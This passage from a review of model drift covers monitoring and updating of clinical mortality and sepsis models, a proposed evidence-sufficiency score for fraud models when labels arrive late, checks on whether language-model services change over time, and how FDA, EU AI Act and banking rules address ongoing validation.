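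This is the strongest recent evidence on a clinical model in live use, but it covers only the first two to about 17 months after launch, depending on the site. It therefore shows how well the model worked at first, but not whether anyone would notice if it later got worse. The alerts were also live, so treatment may have changed some outcomes. Ansari and colleagues measured this kind of bias in simulations.

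More than 100 health care organizations still used the original model in August 2025, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues cite. A hospital can find out that a better model is available only by comparing the two models on its own patients, not from a drift alarm.

Hospitals have also responded to change by switching a model off. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review that mentions drift, reports that a widely used sepsis alert had to be deactivated during the pandemic because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics. The review gives no figures for the model's errors before the shutdown, so the case shows only that switching off a model is practical when staff can still look for sepsis themselves.

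### Updating a mortality model across seven hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested detection followed by repair. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a neural network on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict, each day, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then replayed March 2019 to August 2020 as if the model were in use. The detector ran an MMD test on the model's outputs, so it needed no labels.

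The detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but did find one when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After the change in BNP testing, the model's AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases and by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive disease.

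These large losses for particular groups followed changes in how often doctors ordered a test. The losses may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers examined many diagnostic groups and the biggest drop among many comparisons tends to be partly due to chance. The reported margins of error come from retraining the model five times from different random starts, so they don't account for chance differences in who was admitted.

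Whether the detector found a shift during the pandemic depended on the window. It found none when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with the time before it, but it found one in April 2020 when they used a 14-day window. A hospital that tested only the longer period would have missed the shift during the first wave.

Performance measures could also move in opposite directions. When the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which depends more on the share of alerts that are correct, fell by 0.26. Whether the move helped these patients depends on which errors matter, and neither measure weights errors by the harm they cause.

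To repair the model, Subasri and colleagues updated it whenever the detector signalled drift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals or not updating at all. The best version was trained on the latest 60 days of data, and longer training caused the model to forget older patterns. The researchers chose these settings by comparing many alternatives, but the replay ran to the end of the available data, so no later records were left to test the choice.

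The paper reports an improvement in AUC of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than chance. Yet the same model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups for which the paper gives figures. A misprint seems likely, and the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The study also replayed old records, so no doctor acted on the predictions, and the model was never updated on outcomes that its own predictions had influenced.

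### Fraud decisions before the labels arrive

Fraud labels arrive late, so a bank has to decide how long it can keep trusting its model based on the last confirmed results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a score for this purpose. While labels are missing, the bank estimates parts of the score from seven kinds of proxy, which are signals that stand in for the true outcome.

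| Proxy | What the bank tracks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Changes in the model's risk scores | Misses real drift that leaves the scores alone |
| Feature drift | Changes in the inputs | Also reacts to harmless changes |
| Uncertainty | The model's confidence | The model can be confident and wrong |
| Model disagreement | Different models' predictions for the same case | Models with the same outdated data can agree on a wrong answer |
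| Daily operations | Complaints, manual reviews, overruled decisions | Arrives late and changes for other reasons |
| Early outcomes | The first labels to arrive, scaled up | Fails if customers start reporting faster or slower |
| Substitute labels | Rule-based flags, alerts from card networks | Fraudsters can learn to avoid them |

Early outcomes are among the more useful proxies because they are real labels. Suppose customers normally report 40% of frauds within ten days. If the bank receives 80 reports in that time, it will estimate 200 frauds in total. But if a new phone app raises the share reported early to 50%, 80 reports mean 160 frauds, and the bank's estimate of 200 is 25% too high.

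Firms also estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If a model gives each of 100 payments a 10% probability of fraud, the estimate is 10 frauds, and it stays at 10 even if a new trick raises the true number to 30. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically become too optimistic under real drift, when firms most need them.

The score combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

$$S=A\,(0.2\,C+0.3\,F+0.3\,R+0.2\,P)$$

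C is completeness, the share of recent decisions whose outcomes the bank knows. F is freshness, which starts at 1 and halves about every 35 days as the latest confirmed labels get older. R is reliability, for which Solozobov uses the model's F1 score, a measure that is high only if the model finds most frauds and most of its alerts are correct. P is representativeness, which falls as the inputs move away from the reference data. The multiplier A pulls the whole score down if completeness or reliability falls below a minimum:

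$$A=\min\left(1,\frac{C}{0.6}\right)\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{R}{0.15}\right)$$

Evidence is sufficient at a score of 0.8 or more, degraded between 0.5 and 0.8, and insufficient below 0.5. After 30 days without drift, for example, completeness was 0.88, freshness 0.549, reliability 0.178 and representativeness 0.65. Both minimums were met, and the score was 0.52.

Solozobov tested the score on 590,540 online transactions from a public dataset, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and followed it for another 150. He used the first three proxies in the table and left the other four for later work. In each test he introduced an artificial change, then compared the score a bank could compute from the proxies with the score computed from the true labels.

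| Artificial change | Day 90, from proxies | Day 90, from labels | Day 150, from proxies | Day 150, from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Noise in three inputs | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Noise and flipped labels | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The proxies detected a difference in all five periods when the inputs changed, whether or not labels were also flipped, but detected none when only the labels changed, as expected from the impossibility argument for unlabelled detectors.

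The score falls even without drift, mostly because time passes. It was below 0.5 by day 60 when computed from labels, but not until day 120 when computed from proxies. The bank would therefore have considered its evidence adequate for up to two months after the labels would have shown it was inadequate.

The score also combines how good the model is with how well the bank knows how good it is. The test model's F1 score on its first 30 days was only 0.133. With that F1 score, the total would be about 0.66 even if every label were known, the evidence were perfectly fresh and the inputs were unchanged, so the evidence could never count as sufficient. A bank with excellent evidence that its model is bad should replace the model, but a low score might lead it to collect more labels instead.

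The last row of the table is weak evidence about harm. Relabelling lowered the recorded share of fraud from 3.6% in the first period to 0.2% in the last. If the new labels are correct, there is less fraud to miss, and if they are wrong, the records are corrupted but the model misses no more fraud than before. The score's fall to 0.01 therefore does not mean that customers lost more money.

Solozobov acknowledges that the weights and thresholds are judgments, and that he did not test whether banks would take the right action at each level. An expiry date for evidence is still useful because it prevents a bank from treating an old validation as current. The date depends on the chosen rate of decay. At the rate used here, if a lender's labels take a year to arrive, its evidence would have a freshness of less than 0.001. Solozobov says lenders need a slower rate, but he has not tested the score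 on credit data.

### What changes with language models

A bank eventually learns whether a payment was fraudulent, but a request to summarize a contract has many acceptable answers. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important, so an operator who wants to measure an error rate needs a written standard and people to apply it. If two reviewers agree on only 90% of answers, a rise of a few percentage points in the error rate may reflect only a change of reviewer.

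A second language model can grade far more answers than people can, but an update to the grader looks like a change in the system it grades. The operator can keep the grader fixed and have people check a random sample of its grades, much as PPRM uses a few true labels to correct labels predicted by a model.

The model can also change without the operator's knowledge. Many firms rent access to a language model from a provider, which may update it at any time. The function f then changes while the inputs and the right answers stay the same, so a detector that monitors users' requests would not detect the change.

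The obvious way to check a language-model service for changes is to ask it the same questions repeatedly. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with a few fixed versions of ChatGPT. *ChatLog* (2023) does it more often, putting questions from 21 language benchmarks to ChatGPT every month and every day and storing the answers. The paper suggests that a provider might change the model because of budgets, engineering constraints or legal pressure, but it studies only how the answers change. Both studies concern services from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

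Detecting drift by asking a language model the same questions repeatedly requires a fairly large test set, because even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. If a model answers each of 500 questions correctly 80% of the time, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 77% in one day could easily be chance. With ten answers to each question in each run, the standard error shrinks to 0.8 points, and the same fall would be unlikely to be chance. The operator also has to compare individual answers, because the total can stay the same even when some answers that used to be right are now wrong.

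Testing an assistant on a fixed set of questions can't detect a change in what users ask, because the score stays the same. For example, people who find that an assistant writes good letters may start asking it about medicines. If it makes mistakes more often on medicines than on letters, its overall error rate in use rises, and the harm probably rises faster, because a wrong dose is worse than a clumsy sentence.

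An operator therefore needs both kinds of evidence. The fixed questions show whether the model has changed, and a random sample of real requests, graded for harm, shows how well it serves its current users. To test such a monitor, researchers would need to know when the model or the requests changed, then measure the monitor's false alarms and how long it took to detect each change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study and *ChatLog* were designed to document changes in a service, not to test a monitor.

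### What the rules require

Specialists recommend plans that connect monitoring with action. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for separate warning and stop thresholds, temporary suspension when safety is threatened, and a plan for returning to an earlier version. It treats retraining as one option after an investigation into the cause. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, says that after any update the developer should repeat all the tests from before the first release. According to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on monitoring chest X-rays without labels, current health care guidance stresses that monitoring must be linked to a declared operational and clinical response. Binding rules are less specific than these recommendations.

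In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan. *PRIME 2.0* explains that such a plan can remove the need for a new application each time the manufacturer updates the model. The plan describes the intended changes and the protocol for making them, including how the manufacturer will retrain the model. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and for criteria that an updated model must meet before release.

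Such a plan prescribes a procedure and limits the harm an update can do, to the extent that the tests cover that harm. It does not limit the harm from a model that nobody updates, and manufacturers can choose not to submit a plan.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lives, but it gives no figure. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. If their systems keep learning, they must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. According to Solozobov's summary, Article 72 requires a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. That article alone sets no limit on harm.

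Other articles of the Act come closer to setting a limit and requiring a response. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after safety measures must be acceptable, and providers must test their systems against thresholds they define in advance. The provider therefore chooses the number that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. Article 20 requires a provider who has reason to think that a system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

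An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover a model like the one in Solozobov's experiment.

Bank supervisors required checks on models before the AI Act did. Solozobov cites the US Federal Reserve's guidance SR 11-7, which calls for ongoing validation, including a comparison of predictions with outcomes. The guidance does not define adequate evidence for the months in which outcomes are missing. The international Basel rules require banks to test credit models against realized losses, which are also not known until later. The AI Act's duty to correct a system also depends on what the provider has reason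 to believe. If a lender's labels take a year to arrive, its model can exceed the limit for most of that year before the lender has any reason to act.
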